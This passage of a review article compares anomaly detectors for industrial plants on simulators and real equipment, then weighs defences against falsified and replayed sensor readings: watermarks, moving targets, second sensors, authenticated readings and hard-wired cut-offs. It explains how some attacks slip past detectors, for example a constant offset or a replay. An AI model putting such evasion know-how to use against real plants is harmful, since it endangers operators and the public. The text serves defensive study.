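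They give three reasons for the drop. Sensor noise was 5 to 20 times as strong as in the simulator. The real faults developed gradually, while the simulated ones are sudden and last for the whole run. The plant's controllers also corrected some of the effects, so a fault often showed up in the controllers' commands while the controlled temperature was still normal. In the water tank, a controller that keeps the level at 55 centimetres would hide a leak from anyone watching only the level, but the leak would still show in how far the inlet valve opens.

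In their supporting information, Hartung and colleagues show a simulated run in which a pressure suddenly collapses after about 170 samples. Such faults are so easy to detect that an untrained autoencoder reached an F1 score above 0.93 on the simulator, according to another study they cite.

The comparison may be flawed because between 4% and 24% of the samples in the training recordings were faulty. If the methods learned from those samples, contaminated training data would explain some of the drop. Ozbek and colleagues found on SWaT that such contamination can make detection much worse. The mixture with the cleanest training data, the ethers, did have the highest scores, but three mixtures are too few to show that contamination contributed to the drop.

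Even these recordings are tidier than the data from a working plant, because the researchers removed start-ups and shutdowns. Other real data need similar cleaning. The 2021 evaluation that describes WADI also used records from a sugar factory in Poland and discarded the first 45,000 test samples, which looked unstable although nobody had recorded a fault. An operator would still have to monitor the plant during such periods.

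### The same disturbances on a simulator and a sodium plant

The study by Hartung and colleagues can't separate the effect of the plant from that of the fault, because faults differ from plant to plant. Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory, applied the same set of artificial disturbances to the Tennessee Eastman simulator and to a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels. To keep the two comparable, he disturbed only temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and damper positions, and the commands that control them. He did not disturb the simulator's chemical analysers.

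He tested eleven detectors in four families:

- **Classical:** two scores based on PCA, an isolation forest, and a change-point detector, which scores how fast signals change.
- **Neural:** an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster.
- **Dependency:** two methods that learn which signals normally move together.
- **Causal:** three methods that try to learn which signals drive which others.

The table gives the recall of the best detector in each family, first on the simulator and then on the real plant. Every detector had a false-alarm limit of 0.1% of samples, which is about three false alarms a day for a detector that scores every 30 seconds. The disturbances are at the second of Blakely's four severity levels, so they stay within each signal's permitted range. Two of the nine disturbances need equipment that the simulator lacks. The table leaves out replay, for which every family had a recall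 of 0.00 on both processes.

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00, 0.06 | 0.34, 0.01 | 0.84, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 |
| Small set point changes, as by an operator | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.01, 0.12 | 0.01, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.65 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.02 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Linked signals shifted together | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.41, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.02 | 0.83, 0.09 |
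| Sensor losing precision | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.79, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.07 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.17 |
| Several temperature sensors moved together | –, 1.00 | –, 0.12 | –, 0.02 | –, 1.00 |
| Sensors pinned at abnormal values | –, 1.00 | –, 0.10 | –, 0.02 | –, 0.00 |

On the simulator, the classical family detected every disturbed sample in six of the seven disturbances. On the plant, it did so in five. The only large drop was in its recall on the oscillating flow, which fell from 1.00 to 0.06. The neural family's recall never exceeded 0.12 on the plant. Blakely doesn't know why detection was worse there. Stronger noise, which Hartung and colleagues found in their plant, could hide an oscillation, but he did not test this.

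The classical column somewhat overstates real-world performance because it shows whichever of the four detectors did best on each disturbance. An operator who doesn't know which disturbance is coming would have to run all four, and their false alarms could total 0.4% of samples, or about twelve a day.

The low values on the plant are also not as bad as they look. An hour of attack contains 120 samples, so a recall of 0.06 means about seven flags in that hour, compared with about three a day in normal operation. Staff might well notice such a cluster, unless harmless events also cause bursts of flags.

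The replay test was unusually hard for the detectors. Blakely replaced normal readings with older normal readings, so the remaining sensors had no damage to register. Readings from different hours of steady operation also look much alike, and the detectors had already trained on the ones he replayed. In the simulated water system of Erba and colleagues, by contrast, the replayed readings concealed an attack, and replaying only some signals often raised more alarms.

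Simple limit alarms could not replace the detectors. At this level of severity, Blakely's limit alarm gave no false alarms but missed everything. At the highest level, where disturbances could leave the permitted range, its median recall was only 0.109.

### Why one detector missed a constant offset

The change-point detector was useless against the linked signals that Blakely shifted together, although another classical detector caught them all. The change-point detector adds up three quantities: the change since the last reading, the change in that change, and the variance of recent readings. Suppose a tank's level sensor reports 60.0, 60.2 and 59.9 centimetres. If an attacker adds 5 centimetres, it reports 65.0, 65.2 and 64.9. The changes are +0.2 and −0.3 in both cases, and the variance is also the same. The detector could therefore catch the attack only from the jumps when the offset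 begins and ends.

The same detector perfectly separated four other disturbances from normal data. A plant that picked the detector with the best average score could therefore miss a very simple falsification. Running two detectors that measure different things, such as levels and rates of change, would avoid this.

### Rankings carry over better than rates

An operator might still use a benchmark to choose between detectors, even if their recall changes in the plant. Blakely ranked ten detectors on both processes at the 0.1% budget, using the seven shared disturbances at all four severity levels. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Roughly ten of the 45 pairs of detectors (about 22%) swapped order.

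This is weak evidence. In a test that shuffled the detectors' names, agreement this strong arose by chance about 2% of the time, averaged over five false-alarm budgets. The figure rose to about 16% when only the second level of severity was included. Blakely therefore claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one.

Detector rankings changed more between two disturbances on the same process (median correlations of 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator) than between the plant and the simulator for the same disturbance (0.60). When choosing a detector, testing it against the right attacks may matter more than testing it on the right plant.

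### Simple or neural detectors?

The two 2026 studies disagree about which kind of detector is better on real data.

| | Hartung and colleagues | Blakely |
|---|---|---|
| Real equipment | Small distillation plant | Sodium test loop |
| Target | Faults | Artificial disturbances |
| Simple methods | 4 | 4 |
| Neural methods | 26 | 2 |
| Tuning | Up to 24 hours of running time per method | One fixed configuration |
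| Measure | F1 | Recall at 0.1% false alarms |
| Better on real data | Neural (0.62 against 0.56) | Simple |

In both studies, the group that did better had more entries. The best of 26 methods will usually beat the best of four even if the two groups are equally good on average. The best of four will also usually beat the best of two, though less often.

Tuning probably matters as well. Blakely never adjusted the initial settings of his neural networks. His autoencoder had to compress all 143 channels of the plant into four numbers, while his PCA detector kept enough directions to explain 95% of the variation. The autoencoder's results also depended on the random numbers used in training. A tuned network might have done much better, but tuning requires examples of attacks or faults, which most plants don't have.

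On SWaT, the difference between simple and neural detectors is small. Ozbek and colleagues found that their best neural and best simple detectors had almost the same F1 when trained on clean data. Kravchik and Shabtai also got high detection rates with PCA on three public datasets after carefully selecting signals. It makes sense to start with a simple detector and require evidence from the plant itself before replacing it with a neural one.

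### How far Blakely's results reach

Blakely added the disturbances to recorded data, so the controllers never reacted to them. In a real plant, a false set point would make the controllers move valves and change other signals, which could make the attack easier or harder to detect. Blakely also did not adjust the disturbances to avoid detectors, so the classical detectors' recall of 1.00 does not measure how well they would detect an attacker like the one Erba and colleagues simulated.

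The study also can't show that simulation itself caused the difference. The simulator models a chemical plant and the real facility is a sodium loop, so the type of process changed along with the source of the data. Separating the two effects would require comparing a plant with a simulation of the same plant.

Blakely trained the detectors on the full normal record, including the periods he later used to test them, and set their thresholds on training data. The results therefore don't show how well a detector would perform on future data. The paper is a preprint, and Blakely used AI models to write much of its text and analysis code, which he says he reviewed. Independent replication would be particularly useful.

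The sodium loop's record also covers almost nothing but steady operation. Blakely expects neural detectors to overtake the classical ones in plants that often change state, because a fixed set of PCA directions describes such plants poorly. This can't be tested with his data or with those of Hartung and colleagues.

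## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No detector helps when false readings match those the plant would normally produce. Other defences make such readings harder to fake, or limit the damage when a fake succeeds. Depending on the defence, the drawback is added wear, extra equipment, more false alarms or lost production.

### Secret signals in the commands

A watermark is a small random signal that the controller adds to its commands. The process responds to the signal, so the readings should show its effect. The detector includes the same signal in its forecasts, so the residuals stay the same in normal operation. During a replay, the readings show the effect of an old signal while the forecasts include the current one, so the residuals grow.

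The survey by Liu and colleagues gives formulas for the effect on detection and on control. For a process with one level and one command, they reduce to

- average of r²/σ² in normal operation: 1
- average of r²/σ² during a replay: 1 + 2b²q / (σ²(1 − a²))
- added control cost: ΔJ = (V + b²S)q

Here r is the residual, σ² its normal variance and q the variance of the watermark. The coefficient b is how far one unit of command moves the level in one time step, and a is the single-number version of the matrix 𝒜 from the section on undetectable signals. The control cost J is a weighted sum of squared level errors and squared commands, with weight V on the commands. S measures how much a level error now adds to J later. Detection and J both rise in proportion to q, so changing q to improve one worsens the other.

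In the tank example used to explain 𝒜, the controller corrects half of the level error every minute and the estimator corrects 40% of its prediction error, so a is 0.3. Suppose b is 1 and the residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres. A watermark with a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres a minute, or 4 litres a minute, then raises the average of r²/σ² during a replay from 1 to about 3.2. An alarm set at three times the residual's normal standard deviation sounds about once every 11 minutes instead of once every six hours.

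This controller is optimal if level errors have a weight of 1 and commands a weight of 2, which makes S equal to 2. The watermark then adds 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 to a control cost of about 0.022. This is an eightfold increase, but the standard deviation of the level only grows from 0.13 to 0.27 centimetres, which hardly matters in a tank with 20 centimetres to spare. Most of the effect is on the valve, whose adjustments become about five times as large.

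Researchers usually accept a much smaller increase. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) sets the watermark to add 40% to the lowest achievable cost. In *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems*, Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues (2024) simulated a temperature controller with a cost of 0.79 without a watermark. An ordinary watermark raised the cost to 1.04, and one made from randomly delayed feedback raised it to 0.87.

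### A watermark on a real water network

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tested physical watermarking on the WADI testbed, where six valves feed six consumer tanks and a controller normally adjusts each valve to meet demand. The researchers overrode these controllers and moved the valves at random between 25% and 45% open, a range in which consumers still got enough water on average. Below about 20% and above 45%, the flow hardly responded to the valve. Small movements didn't show up on the flow meter, so the watermark had to be large.

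The detector compared the distribution of recent residuals with the expected distribution. With 250 readings, or about four minutes of data, it caught every replay at five of the six consumers and 71% at the sixth. With only 10 readings, recall ranged from 53% to 88%. The results don't include a false-alarm rate for when the watermark is running.

Ahmed and colleagues list wear and energy use as drawbacks, but consider them minor for modern equipment and cite industrial valves rated for over 200 million cycles. Such a valve would last about 380 years if it moved once a minute. An old valve might not tolerate the extra movement as well. The method also doesn't suit valves that can only be open or closed, like the one on the tank in the first section.

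The replayed recordings came from normal operation without a watermark, which made them easier to recognise. An attacker could instead record the plant while the watermark is running. Those readings still shouldn't match the current commands, but the researchers left that test for future work.

### An attacker who reads the commands

*Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) considers an attacker who can read the commands as well as the readings. This attacker can learn how the process responds to commands and add the matching response to the replayed data. In 500 simulations of a simplified Tennessee Eastman process, the detector raised an alarm in a median of more than 90% of time steps against an attacker who saw only the readings, and about 20% against one who also saw the commands.

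Rubio-Hernán and colleagues then switched the watermark between three random distributions, so that the attacker had less time to learn each one. Detection improved, and switching every 7 time steps worked better than switching every 20. However, switching doesn't stop a covert attacker who already has an exact model of a linear process, because that attacker doesn't need to learn anything.

A controller can also vary the strength of the watermark. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) trains a program by trial and error to keep the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthen it when the residuals suggest a replay. The paper tests the program on an emulated machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a real stepper motor, and reports faster detection and less loss of control performance than with fixed watermarks. The program needs a simulator fitted to the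 plant's normal data and separate tuning for each process. The tests used replay attacks, so they don't show what happens when an attacker tries to keep the residuals from indicating an attack so that the watermark stays weak.

### Varying the process itself

A plant can also secretly change its parameters so that the attacker's model of it becomes wrong. Researchers call this a moving target defence, and Weerakkody and colleagues present it and watermarking as ways to actively expose attacks.

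For example, a main pipe splits into two branches, with a meter on each branch and one on the main. The first branch normally carries twice as much as the second, so the readings might be 10, 5 and 15 litres a minute. An attacker who knows this ratio adds 2, 1 and 3 to report 12, 6 and 18, which looks consistent. Staff then adjust a valve so that the branches share the flow equally. The true readings become 7.5, 7.5 and 15, and the same additions produce 9.5, 8.5 and 18. The reported branch readings still add up to the main reading, but they should be equal and aren't. But an attacker who can read the meters will notice the new ratio and correct the additions.

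In power grids, operators can do something similar by changing how easily current flows through certain lines. In *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid*, Sun, Esnaola and Poor (2024) show that an attacker may need to know only which lines vary, not their new values, to construct false data that pass the residual test. They also give a condition on the choice of lines that rules out such attacks, so varying a few convenient lines may achieve little. They checked their results in simulations of standard test grids.

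*A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) proposes random changes to the control system itself and reports that they expose even very stealthy attacks. It leaves for future work the question of where a real plant could introduce such changes. An old plant may have no spare parameter to vary, and a badly timed change could disturb production. *BALLAST* (2026) criticises an earlier method of reconfiguring plant networks for considering message delays but not the safety of the process during the change. The paper proposes a safety check on a digital twin, a simulation of the plant.

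### Evidence that the attacker doesn't control

Secrets lose their value once an attacker has learned them. Evidence from a source that the attacker can't reach doesn't have this weakness.

The cheapest way to detect an attack may be to have the already installed PLC check physical invariants, which are relations that must always hold, such as the tank's water balance. The PLC receives the readings before the supervisory computer does, so an attacker who alters them between the two can't affect the check. An attacker who falsifies the readings before they reach the PLC has to keep them consistent with the invariants to avoid detection, but one who has taken over the PLC can delete the check.

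Rules also need to cover readings that stop changing, because the rule-based detector that Erba and Tippenhauer tested missed every attack when the readings were constant. For the tank, a rule that the valve must open at least once every 90 minutes would expose frozen readings, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever staff stopped the process.

How well physical models resist falsified readings depends on the attacker. Erba and Tippenhauer point to two earlier studies that reached different conclusions about the same type of detector, an extended Kalman filter, because they assumed different attackers.

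### A second sensor

A second level sensor with its own wiring and display gives stronger evidence, because it limits the total error, not just how fast the error grows. If an alarm sounds when the two readings differ by 1.5 centimetres, it catches the earlier drift of 0.1 centimetres a minute, which was lost in the noise, after about 15 minutes. An attacker who slows the drift still sets off the alarm at 1.5 centimetres.

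False alarms should be rare. If each sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres, a difference of 1.5 centimetres would occur by chance about once in 16 years of readings taken every minute. In practice, dirt and drift would cause more alarms, and staff would have to recalibrate both sensors. The attacker has to falsify both sensors, which is easy if both connect to the same PLC. A second sensor on the same PLC therefore protects against faults but gives little protection against an intruder.

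Side channels can serve as independent sensors without touching the process. A meter on a pump's power supply shows whether the pump is running, whatever the PLC reports, and a microphone may pick up water flowing through a supposedly closed valve. These signals usually confirm whether equipment is on or off, but are less suited to catching a slightly wrong level reading.

Each sensor's measurement noise can also act as its fingerprint. Of the nine detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer reviewed, only two fully checked agreement between sensors, change over time and statistical properties such as noise. One was the support vector machine that resisted every attack except full replay. Erba and Tippenhauer did not attack the other, which used sensor fingerprints. They warn that sensor drift can cause false alarms in statistical checks. Replay is also likely to be a problem for fingerprints, because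 the replayed readings contain the genuine sensor's noise.

### Authenticated measurements

A sensor can attach to each reading a short code calculated from the reading, a running counter and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the codes differ. An attacker on the network can't alter a reading undetected without the key, and the counter lets the receiver detect replayed readings. Noise doesn't affect the calculation, so false alarms come only from faults in the equipment.

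According to Rubio-Hernán and colleagues, old plants rarely protect their messages against tampering, partly because most industrial protocols were not built for security. The widely used protocol DNP3 has an extension that authenticates messages, and the AGA-12 standard adds cryptographic protection but is expensive to deploy. A safety layer for a third protocol protects against transmission errors but not against deliberate changes. An old sensor may lack the computing power for these protections, in which case the plant has to replace it or add a device beside it.

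Ferrari and Teixeira (2020), in *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks*, propose a scheme in which a filter at the sensor scrambles the signal and a matching filter at the controller restores it. The scheme is lighter than proper cryptography, but its guarantees are weaker. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, such watermarks don't worsen control when there is no attack, unlike random signals added to the commands.

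Neither method helps if the attacker tampers with the sensor itself, for example by heating a thermometer, since the sensor then signs a false value. A compromised PLC that holds the keys can also sign false values.

### Training detectors on disguised attacks

Plants can improve the detector's training without new equipment. In adversarial training, engineers alter recorded attacks until a model classifies them as normal, then train a detector on the altered versions, labelled as attacks.

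*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* reports that this method detected SWaT attacks with 95% accuracy. The researchers generated 112,480 altered samples, added them to 410,400 samples of normal operation and trained three classifiers built from decision trees. They tested these on the SWaT recording with attacks, which contains 53,900 attacked samples and 396,019 normal ones. The table gives each classifier's worst and best results.

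| Classifier | Attacked samples flagged | Recall | Normal samples flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 46 to 31,973 | 0.1–59% | 65–84 | 88–95% |
| Random forest | 0 | 0% | 0 | 88% |
| Gradient boosting | 33,664 to 34,060 | 62–63% | 0 | 95–96% |

The random forest never raised an alarm but was still 88% accurate, because 88% of the samples were normal. The paper reports a recall of 1.0 for it, but this is the share of normal samples it recognised. Gradient boosting caught 63% of attacked samples with no false alarms.

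Even that result is weak evidence for the method. The researchers made the altered samples from the same recording they used for the test, so the classifiers had already trained on variants of the attacks they had to find. Recall could be much lower on unfamiliar attacks, as it was in tests by Kus and colleagues. The test attacks were also undisguised, and no attacker tried to get past the retrained classifiers, so the paper doesn't show whether the training protects against evasion.

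Ensembles combine several detectors, so that false readings have to get past all of them. This helps most if the detectors measure different things, such as levels and rates of change. Networks that all learn to reproduce normal readings may share a weakness, and Erba and colleagues got the same type of falsified data past three different network designs. Combining detectors also adds up their false alarms, as it would with Blakely's four classical detectors.

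Physics-informed models build known laws into the training. A network for the tank might learn to minimise

forecast error + λ × (change in level − (inflow − outflow) / floor area)²

where λ determines how heavily a violation of the water balance counts. This should make its forecasts more reliable in states that the training data lack. But the false readings in a covert attack obey the same laws, so the network has no reason to reject them. Written rules beside the network have the same limit, as the 2021 study on SWaT and WADI showed.

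### Do the gains survive an attacker who adapts?

A defence that works only until the attacker learns about it may still be worth having against replays and crude falsifications. But plant operators shouldn't rely on the recall measured in tests where the attacker didn't adapt to the defence.

Few recent tests use an attacker who responds to the defence. Pasikhani and colleagues let the attacker keep learning while the defenders retrained, which removed part of the gain in recall. The 2025 SWaT study had no adaptive attacker, and the *DynaMark* tests used replays. There appear to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 of a defended running plant in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to defeat it.

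The older results suggest such tests would find that defences relying on secrecy weaken once the attacker learns the secret. The attacker who read the commands overcame most of a watermark's benefit, and knowing which lines vary can be enough to defeat a defence that keeps changing the power grid. Defences that remove access should work better, because an attacker can study a second sensor for months and still be unable to change its reading.

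### Limiting the damage

A plant can also limit the harm from attacks it fails to detect. The tank in the first section could have a float switch at 95 centimetres that cuts power to the inlet valve, and a spring that closes the valve whenever the power fails. The switch isn't connected to the PLC, so false readings and altered programs don't affect it.

Hard-wiring the cut-off matters because an attacker who controls the commands could block a cut-off that depends on them. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the consumer tanks on WADI also have level switches, but there a full tank triggers a command that closes the inlet valve and opens the drain. In the US campaign of 2026, attackers disabled shutdown and alarm logic that ran in software.

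A cut-off can itself become a target. Kravchik and colleagues designed their attacks on the simulated chemical plant to force a safety shutdown, which would be enough for an attacker who wants to stop production. False trips also interrupt production, and staff have to test the switch regularly because nothing indicates when its float is stuck.

Limits on how fast the process can change give staff more time. If a narrower inlet pipe lets in 25 litres a minute instead of 40 while the pump draws off 20, the level rises by 0.25 centimetres a minute, and the tank takes 80 minutes instead of 20 to go from 80 centimetres to overflowing. However, a normal filling from 40 to 80 centimetres also slows, from 40 minutes to 160. A software limit on valve movements is cheaper and easier to adjust, but an attacker who can change the PLC's program can remove it. An overflow pipe that carries the full inflow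 to a drain prevents the flood without slowing the process, but it only suits liquids that are safe to drain.

Manual fallback works if staff have true readings and still know how to run the equipment by hand. Practising this is also part of the joint guidance on AI in plants. Checking the level with a rod once a day takes a few minutes, but it would not stop an attack that is over in twenty minutes.

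Network separation makes it harder for an attacker to reach the signals. A one-way link, for example, can send readings from the plant to the office but physically can't carry commands back. The plant loses remote maintenance through that link, and an attacker can still get in through a contractor's laptop. Separation inside the plant also helps. If the level sensor and the flow meter report through different PLCs on different networks, one break-in no longer exposes both.

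The benefit of these measures depends on the plant and is hard to express as a recall figure. But engineers can calculate it in advance, as with the narrower pipe, without guessing how clever the attacker will be.

| Defence | Attacker assumed | Test setting | False alarms | Cost to an old plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in commands | Replays old readings | WADI testbed | No rate reported | Needs adjustable valves; more wear |
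| Watermark of varying strength | Replays old readings | Emulator, simulation, stepper motor | Depend on the threshold | Simulator and tuning for each process |
| Varying grid parameters | Knows which lines vary | Simulated power grids | Depend on the threshold | Controllable equipment; risk of disturbance |
| Rules extracted from data | Reports constant readings | Simulated water system | Rise when the plant changes | Low if data exist; regular revision |
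| Second sensor | Can't reach its wiring | Calculated for the tank | Rare, mostly from drift | Sensor, wiring, calibration |
| Authenticated readings | On the network, without the key | Not tested on a plant here | Only from faults | New sensors or added devices |
| Adversarial training | None who adapts | Recorded SWaT data | None for the best classifier | Low; needs recorded attacks |
| Hard-wired cut-off | Controls PLC and network | Calculated for the tank | False trips stop production | Switch, installation, regular tests |

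An old plant with on/off valves can't use a watermark, and its sensors probably can't sign their readings. It can still install a float switch and an independently wired sensor, since neither depends on the age of the PLC. Both also protect against ordinary faults, which makes the expense easier to justify when nobody knows how likely an attack is.
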